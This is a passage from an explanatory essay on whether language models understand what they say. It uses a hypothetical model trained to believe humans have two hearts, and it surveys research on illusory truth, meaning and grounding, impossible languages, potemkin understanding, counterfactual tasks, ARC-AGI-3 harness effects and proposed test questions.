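Psychologists have studied the effect of repetition more directly. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later judge how true those statements and some new ones are. They tend to judge the repeated statements truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A 2026 review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect and its determinants*, describes the effect in people aged 5 to 80. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27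 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

Repeating a statement can make it seem truer to people even when they know better. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite later experiments that found the effect for highly implausible statements too.

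Fazio and colleagues explained their result with a model in which people consult their knowledge only if a statement does not feel familiar and easy to read. Let F be the probability that someone relies on this feeling of ease, K the probability that they retrieve the relevant knowledge, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither. The probability that they call a false statement true is then

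F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

In a rival model, people search their knowledge first and rely on ease only if the search fails:

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. In the model where ease comes first, the probability of accepting the falsehood rises from 14.5% to 33.5%. In the model where knowledge comes first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%. So repetition could do much to persuade a doctor that people have two hearts under the first model, but not under the second.

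The data of Fazio and colleagues favoured the model where ease comes first. However, *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revised both models and found that they fitted the earlier data about equally well. It then reported two new experiments, with 324 participants in all, designed to separate the models. The results supported the one where knowledge comes first. Good knowledge of anatomy may therefore protect people better than the title of the 2015 paper suggests.

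The acceptance premise also describes something much stronger than judging a repeated statement to be truer. Nobody in the experiments had to reason from the statement, and someone who finds a claim slightly more believable after reading it several times might not use it to count the hearts in a room. The experiments make it unlikely that people who understand a subject are completely immune to repetition, but they don't show that repetition alone could replace what those people know.

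In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out that people regularly make reasoning errors and nobody concludes that humans can't think. They ask for the same caution with language models. The comparison is fair up to a point, but we have plenty of other evidence that people can think. Whether language models can think is still in dispute, so it is reasonable to give their errors more weight until other evidence settles the question.

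### Bodies, words and meaning

Critics could reply to their opponents that anatomists were able to open a skull and look for the rete mirabile, and eventually did. A model that has only text cannot examine a body, so it might repeat Galen's error forever.

The two differ in how well they can correct themselves, but this is less clearly a difference in understanding. Most people have never seen a human heart and know they have only one because others told them. Historians can't observe ancient Rome, but some understand it well from written sources. The ability to check also helped anatomists little while they trusted Galen more than what they saw.

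Bender and Koller (2020) make a more fundamental objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system trained only on form (the words and their order) has no way to learn meaning. An old comparison by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad shows why this argument is appealing. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a symbol but will find only more symbols. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, since it learns which words go together but never encounters an actual heart.

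If Bender and Koller are right, a model trained only on text doesn't know what "heart" means, even if all of that text is accurate. So the two-hearts example adds no support to their argument, or to Searle's.

Millière and Buckner survey several answers that philosophers have given to the objection. One draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names. People can refer to someone by name even if most of what they believe about that person is false, because they got the name from others in a chain that leads back to the person. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. On this view, the two-hearts model can refer to real hearts even if it is wrong about their number. Critics reply that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything.

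Another answer is that a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and from the inferences it supports. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text contains much evidence about these connections, so a model could learn them without sensory experience. But if every connection contributes to a word's meaning, a model that has learned "two hearts" may no longer mean the same thing by "heart" as we do. It would then be unclear whether the model holds a false belief about hearts or a belief about something else.

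Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds an argument from translation. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from models of different languages without giving the models any translated text. This works because the internal representations of words are arranged similarly in each language, so one arrangement can be fitted to the other. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations within each language. The result is good evidence that text carries information about what words stand for, though a critic could say that a similar arrangement still does not connect words to the things themselves.

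Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained only on form. Applying it to current chatbots requires further argument, because they also go through posttraining and many accept pictures.

### Flat earths and impossible languages

A better-known version of the two-hearts argument appeared in the New York Times in March 2023. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that systems such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argued that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, and that they learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as human ones. People, they wrote, are born with a universal grammar that limits the languages they can learn, and are also limited in the explanations they can rationally consider.

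Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered English text to create artificial languages with unnatural structures, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch several times on each language. The models learned some of these languages less easily than English.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that only two of the languages were clearly harder, while the models learned several others almost as easily as English. The hardest consisted of randomly shuffled words, which any learner would find harder to predict because their order contains no pattern. This result therefore doesn't show that the models prefer the languages humans can learn.

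Reversed sentences make a fairer test. The probability of a whole sentence is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities of its words from first to last or from last to first:

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c)

A perfect predictor would therefore have the same total loss in both directions. If a model learns reversed text less well, the difference must come from how it learns.

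*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports an experiment with nine natural languages and six kinds of alteration, some of which reversed the text. GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. When the text was fully reversed, GPT-2 showed no advantage for the natural version in seven of the nine languages, including English and Italian, where it learned the reversed text more easily. The natural version had the most consistent advantage over text with locally shuffled words, in eight of the nine languages.

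*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that a small GPT-2 model reached a lower loss on natural language (0.83) than on reversed text (1.81) or a language in which negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even (1.63). The researchers trained only one model per language, so they could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

The experiments so far refute the claim that language models learn every impossible language as easily as a natural one, but they do not show a general preference for natural languages. They also used a small model with an old design, and newer models might behave differently.

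None of this is very relevant to whether a model can learn that the earth is flat. "The earth is flat" is a grammatically normal English sentence, so a model could find every impossible language difficult and still learn the falsehood. Krestnikov's results on coherent errors are more relevant, and they partly support Chomsky and colleagues. But people can also learn either that the earth is flat or that it is round. Children who hear only that it is flat will usually believe it, and people who now know that it is round once had to learn this. Understanding depends on how a learner responds to evidence against a flat earth, such as ships that disappear hull first over the horizon.

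### Whether understanding has to be true

Suppose a two-hearts model has connected its false claim with everything else it has learned. It can explain how the two hearts share the work, what happens when one fails, and why a nurse checks two pulses. Its account is consistent and detailed, but it doesn't match human anatomy.

Some philosophers hold that understanding has to be true, just as knowledge does. On this view, nobody can understand why people have two hearts, because people have only one. At most, the two-hearts model understands a false theory, as a historian of medicine can understand Galen's theory of animal spirit in detail even though it is false. The model might then understand an imaginary body very well while understanding the human body poorly.

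A strict version of this requirement would exclude almost everyone, since even experts believe some false things about their subject. Many philosophers therefore require only the central claims to be true. Whether the model meets this weaker requirement depends on which claims are central. The number of hearts seems central to the layout of the circulation, but less so to how a valve works.

Others think that an account can provide understanding even if its central claims are false. Copernicus believed that the planets moved in combinations of circles, and Kepler later showed that their orbits are ellipses. Yet Copernicus seems to have understood the solar system better than astronomers who placed the earth at its centre, because his account was closer to the truth and got important relations right.

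This more generous view only partly helps the two-hearts model. Copernicus's circles are close to the real orbits, but the second heart is not an approximation of anything in a normal human body, and it would mislead a doctor whenever the number of hearts matters. Any understanding the model had would come from the parts of its account that remain true without the extra heart.

The dispute therefore affects what and how much we should say the model understands. But it gives no reason to equate a model that has one false belief in an otherwise accurate account with one that has only memorised the phrase "two hearts".

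### What the accounts of understanding conclude

On a model-based account, whether accepting the anatomy shows a lack of understanding depends on what is inside the language model. If the model connected the false number to what it had learned about the rest of the body, it would have grasped some dependencies despite getting one part wrong. An error does not show that a system represents nothing. Millière and Buckner explain that error is closer to being a sign of representation, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. If a state in a frog's brain counted as representing whatever triggered it, whether a fly or a bee, it could never be mistaken.

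Calling a state mistaken requires a standard for what it is supposed to represent. Many philosophers find this standard in the process that produced the state. Pretraining favours states that help to predict text, so a state that leads the model to write "two" in the false corpus is doing what training selected it for. It may correctly represent what the writers say without representing bodies at all. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that posttraining can change this because it rewards factually accurate answers, so a state selected for accuracy can be wrong about the world.

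On an ability-based account, whether the two-hearts model understands anatomy depends on which questions it is asked. It might do well on questions about its imaginary body, and on the many questions about real bodies that don't involve the number of hearts. It would do badly with a scan, an operation or a patient whose only heart has stopped. Someone who defines the relevant ability as dealing with real patients will find the model's understanding seriously deficient.

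Van Dijk and colleagues take the more pragmatic view that we attribute understanding to other people because it helps us predict what they will do without knowing what happens in their brains. If saying that a model thinks people have two hearts let us predict its answers across many subjects, that description would be useful for the same reason. It would be less useful if the model dropped the claim whenever someone rephrased the question.

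Much of the debate concerns the narrower question of whether language models understand the words they use. Søgaard divides this understanding into two parts. Inferential semantics covers the relations between pieces of text, for example that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential semantics covers the relation between words and the things they stand for. He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth. The last column of the table applies each position to the two-hearts model.

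| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | The two-hearts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | No | No | Understands neither "heart" nor "two hearts" |
| Only inference | Yes | No | Can work out what two hearts would imply, but its words are not about hearts |
| Reference through internal structure | Yes | Yes, if the structure matches the world well enough | Refers to hearts if enough of the surrounding structure is right |
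| Reference through other people's words | Yes | Yes | Refers to hearts and is wrong about their number |
| Reference only in chatbots | Yes | Only after learning from human feedback | Refers to hearts only once it is a chatbot |
| Søgaard | Yes | Yes, through both structure and other people's words | Refers to hearts, with an error in its internal structure |

Only the first position denies that the model can follow what its own claims imply. Søgaard doubts that its supporters really mean this, because it would imply that language models had memorised every inference they make. He also rejects the view that only chatbots can refer to things. On that view, if a pretrained model already worked so well that human feedback left its weights unchanged, the chatbot would understand language but the identical original would not.

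He objects that relying only on other people's words would make reference too easy. A model that had learned only that a full stop often precedes a capital letter would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model.

Understanding the word "heart" is also easier than understanding how blood circulates. Most people who use the word correctly could not explain why the heart has four chambers. We could therefore conclude that a model understands language without knowing how well it understands the body.

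### Consciousness and moral status

Deciding whether a model understands something doesn't settle whether it is conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. Someone who defines understanding as an internal representation or a set of abilities can say that a system understands how blood circulates even if it experiences nothing.

The main arguments about machine consciousness do not depend on whether a system's beliefs are true. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think that consciousness depends on biology, which a computer lacks. Others think that a machine could be conscious but that language models lack features required by leading theories, such as recurrent processing, in which activity loops back through a network, or a "global workspace" that makes information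 available to many parts of a system at once. Whether a model has these features is independent of whether it gives the correct number of human hearts.

The public is more willing to see consciousness in chatbots. In a survey of American adults that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more. Fluent answers may encourage this belief, but they are no better evidence of experience than the answer "ten" is of understanding.

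Whether a language model understands anatomy is a separate question from whether it has moral status, which means that its interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think moral status depends on whether a being can suffer or enjoy anything. A newborn baby knows nothing about the circulation of blood, but its pain still matters. Likewise, if a language model could suffer, its suffering would matter even if it believed in two hearts. Explaining the human heart perfectly would not give a model an interest in how people treat it if it could not suffer or enjoy anything.

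## Tests that separate understanding from a good fit

Developers test language models with questions from medical exams, school exams or competitions and report the share the model gets right. A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on similar questions, but weaker evidence about how it will do on other tasks. For example, the model that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly predicted the forces on them badly.

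### Why exams work for people

An exam can show whether a person understands a subject, even though it contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and each way leads to a recognisable pattern of mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every one they write, so one well-chosen question exposes the misunderstanding.

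They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant statement or example x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person can answer every question in S correctly only if they understand the concept. But this rule covers only the interpretations in Fₕ, which are those a person could have. A language model might have an interpretation outside Fₕ that is correct for every question in S and wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that had facades with nothing behind them. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands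 concepts in the same ways people do.

Any student who can correctly explain how the heart pumps blood to the lungs and the rest of the body also knows whether somebody could walk home after their only heart had stopped, so an examiner has no need to ask. The examiner would have to ask a language model, because it might give the correct explanation and still get this question wrong.

### Defining a concept and using it

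Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, zero-sum games and the sunk cost fallacy. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

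The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports the classification result as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means chance. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

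A model might represent a concept wrongly but consistently, or in several conflicting ways. To find out which, the researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classification contradicted what it had written in about 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. But when o3-mini had to write new questions about concepts it had got right, answer them and mark the answers, its marks differed from the expected ones in about 33% of cases, slightly more than the average for all models.

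These failures are good evidence that we can infer less from a model's correct definition than from a person's. The models completed most of the tasks, so the failures don't show that they had no grasp of the concepts. A model that passed would have shown that it could use the concepts it defined, as people usually can.

The main objection is that some of the tasks are difficult for people too. In one, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with distinct payoffs so that exactly the required number of outcomes were Pareto optimal (no player could do better without another doing worse). A student could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how often people would fail the other tasks. The formal definition is also very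 strict, because a single wrong answer outside the keystone counts as potemkin understanding.

The seven models date from early 2025 or before. In a more recent test, models had to judge definitions instead of writing them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that all the models accepted the same 69 deliberately falsified definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected, and sometimes a reasoning model identified the problem and then dismissed it. One false definition described a standby element as taking over after a failure, without specifying that the failure has to be in the primary element. An engineer might supply the missing words without noticing, so accepting this definition is not clearly a misunderstanding.

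### The same question in other words

Someone who knows that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus will give the same answer to a question about either. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) used this idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege to test GPT-3.5. The model paraphrased an English question or translated it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish. It then answered both versions, and the researchers counted how often the two answers had the same meaning. Since the model had written the second version itself, it should have treated the two as equivalent if it understood them.

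A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, such as naming Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German, when the capital is Rabat.

The program picked tokens partly at random, so the researchers also asked each English question twice in identical words. For questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, the two answers matched in 88.9% of cases. When the second question was a paraphrase, they matched in only 61.5%. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the English and German answers matched in 51.2% of cases. On a task about plausible causes and effects, the match rate was always above 84%.

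Poor translation explains little of this inconsistency. Native speakers judged the translated instructions largely correct, and replacing the model's own translations of the test material with existing reference translations made it less consistent in six of seven cases. The language in which the model learned a fact seems to matter more. For example, it gave the birth years of Dutch writers correctly almost four percentage points more often when asked in Dutch than on average across all five languages.

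A failure on this test suggests that a model's knowledge is partly tied to particular wordings. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model could have learned the correct answer separately in each language, and Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly provides negative evidence. They also point out that matching wrong answers are better evidence of a shared representation than matching right ones, because a model is less likely to have learned the same mistake twice.

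A false claim can test whether what a model learns in one language carries over to another. Suppose the English part of the training text said that people have two hearts, while the Swedish part was accurate. If the model answered "two" in Swedish as well as English, the claim would have spread beyond the sentences in which the model learned it. If it answered "two" in English but "one" in Swedish, it would probably have learned two separate sets of phrases.

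The experiment used a single model from June 2023, so its numbers are out of date. The method still works on any model that makes some mistakes. A model that answers every question correctly in every language is consistent simply because all its answers are correct.

### Changing the rules

A person who understands addition can learn to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the number nine is written 10. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, one starts with 7 + 2, which is nine, then writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so the answer is 100. The method is the same as in base 10, but the base-10 answer, 89, is wrong.

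In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks in this way. They reasoned that a model with a general method should do about equally well under both sets of rules, while a model that had learned only the usual case should do worse under the new ones. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Correct under the usual rule | Correct under the changed rule |
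|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting positions | 87.8% | 53.6% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | All compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

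A model could fail because it missed the instruction. To check this, the researchers asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, and GPT-4 got 90% of them right. It could usually follow the new rule in these questions but often didn't apply it throughout a sum. The vision models that counted four legs on a five-legged animal also gave the answer that fits the usual case.

Familiarity also affected the results. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and GPT-4 did better in them (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%), although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. A model that had only memorised sums could hardly have improved so much. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. They also found that models which did better under the usual rules generally did better under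 the changed ones.

The logic task is the closest to the two-hearts example, because the model had to reason from premises it had learned were false. GPT-4 solved 13 fewer of the 81 problems when the premises contradicted common sense. This is a real weakness but a much smaller one than in arithmetic, so the model could usually follow an argument even when the premises contradicted what it had learned.

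The changed tasks may be harder for everyone, not just for models. Most people have never added in base 9 and would also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues expect that people would succeed with enough time, but they did not test this. The training text may also have included some of the changed tasks, in which case a good score would overstate how well a model adapts.

These results are from early 2023. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. If so, the figures for base 9 are a poor guide to what current models can do. Comparing results under usual and changed rules remains useful if testers choose changes that are still unfamiliar.

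### Keeping the grammar and changing the words

A model might also recognise the type of a question from its grammar and make too little use of what the words mean. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "syntactic template" for a recurring sequence of word types, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris undefined?" have the same template, but only the first is a sensible question. If a model answers "France" to both, it may be responding to the template.

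The researchers finetuned OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own template. A sentence about a country might read that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They then changed the words or the template and measured how often the model still gave the right name. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

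| Change to the sentence | With the template for that kind of fact | With the template for another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same grammatical type | 13% | 24% |
| Same meaning in a new sentence structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed the score, but using the wrong template cut it by more than half when the words were otherwise unchanged. In the study's most striking example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this is not typical. Random words reduced the score to between 13% and 24% across the three model sizes, so the score did depend on the sentence making some sense.

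The training examples may have encouraged this behaviour. The researchers deliberately kept the wording neutral, so that a sentence about a country did not mention location. This left the template as one of the few clues to which fact the sentence was about, and a person trained on the same sentences might have relied on it too.

Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in released models. For example, GPT-4o's score at judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 69% to 36% after the researchers replaced words with synonyms. But they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so a lower score on the other templates was likely whatever the cause. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what these models had trained on. They also tested no reasoning models.

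A model that passes this test responds to the content of a question as well as its form. A failure is less conclusive, because a helpful reader often treats an odd word as a mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If a two-hearts model answered "two" when asked how many hearts a person lacks, it might have ignored the word "lacks" or treated it as a typing error. Asking the model to point out anything strange in the question would help distinguish these two explanations.

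### GPT-6 Astra and the system under test

In September 2026 a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed to make memorised answers useless. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model with two different harnesses and reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model retains from one step to the next.

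With the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning the testers allowed, but this doesn't explain the gap. With reasoning effort set to "high" in both cases, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and at "none" it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

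In the question "Does S understand T?", S is Astra with its own notes for one score and Astra with its preserved reasoning for the other, so neither should be called the model's true score. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse, and we would want to know about the forgetting before judging how well they understood the game. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and thinks that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human) should manage with it.

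Comparisons of scores can go wrong when people leave out the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July 2026 that preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its scores on the benchmark. Testing a two-hearts model would require the same care, since it might answer "one" only because it had searched the web.

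On an ability-based account, 99.9% is strong evidence that Astra with OpenAI's harness understands these games. Nobody told it the rules, and a look-up table would have had no entries for the games. ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, so it did not succeed just by trying everything. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) supports this reading of such results, arguing that understanding often means knowing how to do something, not merely knowing that something is true.

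Somebody with a model-based account of understanding would find Astra's notes more interesting than its score. Astra recorded objects, positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own, which ARC Prize describes as a symbolic world model. The notes might still be a poor guide to how Astra chose its moves, as Claude's explanation was to how it did addition. A researcher could test this by changing one note, such as an object's position, and checking whether the next moves fit the change. Researchers ran a similar experiment on Othello-GPT when they changed a disc on its internal board.

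Either way, the result is about a narrow T. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The scores show that such systems can handle tasks that don't closely resemble their training text, but they aren't evidence of how Astra would treat a false claim about the body.

### Five questions for a two-hearts model

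The same ideas apply to the example of the two hearts. Suppose a model's training text nearly always gives the number of human hearts as two, but describes first aid, surgery and transplants accurately. The tester switches off web search and asks five questions. The model's answers can be compared with those of three imaginary systems. The first, a look-up system, finds the stored passage closest to the question. The second, a patchwork of shortcuts, applies many small rules such as "multiply the number of people by two". The third understands the circulation and connects the number of hearts with it.

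*How many hearts does a human being have?* All three answer "two". The question only confirms that the model has learned the claim.

*Someone has collapsed and has no pulse. What should I do, and why does it work?* The standard advice is to call for help and press hard and fast on the centre of the chest. Any of the systems could repeat this advice, so the explanation matters more. If people had two hearts, a missing pulse would suggest that both had stopped, and a first-aider would need to know whether pressing in one place would work for both.

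*If 400 people donate their hearts after death this year, how many heart transplants can surgeons carry out at most?* If people had two hearts, the answer would be 800, assuming each patient needed only one. A model could get this answer with a shortcut, so the tester should also ask what else would be different. A person might be able to donate one heart while alive, as people do with kidneys, and fewer patients might need a transplant because they would have a spare. Neither of these consequences fits the accurate descriptions of transplants in the training text.

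If a model says that people have two hearts, a tester can ask it, "Does anything you know about medicine conflict with your answer about the number of hearts?" The clearest conflict is with heart surgery, because the machine that pumps the blood might be unnecessary if a second heart were still beating. The question may also lead a model to invent a conflict, so the tester should ask the same question about a true claim, such as that people normally have two kidneys. A model that reported equally serious conflicts in both cases would only be following the cue in the question.

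*Suppose that one heart pumps blood only through the lungs and the other only through the rest of the body. What happens if the first one stops? What if each heart pumped blood through both?* In the first arrangement, little blood would get through the lungs, and the second heart would soon have too little to pump. If each heart pumped blood through both, the remaining heart could keep some blood moving everywhere. Both arrangements have two hearts, so a rule based only on the number of hearts can't produce the different answers. Accurate text about real hearts contains the necessary information in another form, because the two halves of a real heart work like the first arrangement.

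| Question | Look-up system | Patchwork of shortcuts | System that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hearts | "Two" | "Two" | "Two", perhaps with doubts |
| First aid | Standard advice and explanation, with one heart | Standard advice, with "both hearts" in place of "the heart" | Standard advice, and notices that it was designed for one heart |
| Transplants | A stored statistic, or no useful answer | 800, but no further consequences | 800, living donors and fewer patients in need, and notices that real transplants don't work this way |
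| Contradictions | None, or a stored list of objections | Some real conflicts and some invented ones, including for kidneys | Explains the conflict with heart surgery, finds no similar one for kidneys, and becomes less sure of two hearts |
| Changed circulation | The usual description of cardiac arrest | "The other heart takes over" in both cases | Different answers for the two arrangements, with reasons |

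A real model might fall between these columns, for example by working out the changed circulation but missing the conflict with surgery. A single answer would prove little, since any system can make a mistake, so the tester should repeat each question in several wordings and languages. The tester should also put the same questions to a model trained on accurate text, telling it to suppose that people have two hearts. If that model also failed on the changed circulation, the false training text would not explain the failure.

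Researchers could also run this test on people, a comparison that several of the experiments lack. Volunteers already know how many hearts they have, so they could instead read a short textbook about an invented animal, with one false number and accurate descriptions that conflict with it. If most of them also overlooked the conflict, a model's failure to notice it would be weak evidence that it lacks understanding.

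The last two questions matter more than those about first aid and transplants, because a model could apply the two-hearts claim everywhere and defend it against every objection without noticing what is wrong with it.

A large enough patchwork could pass all five questions. On an ability-based account, it would then understand this part of the subject if it also coped with further changes. Someone who holds a model-based account would still want to look inside it. The questions lose their value once they are public, because a later model may learn the answers from its training text. A tester would then have to invent another arrangement, such as three hearts with a valve between two of them, and work out what should happen before asking the model.
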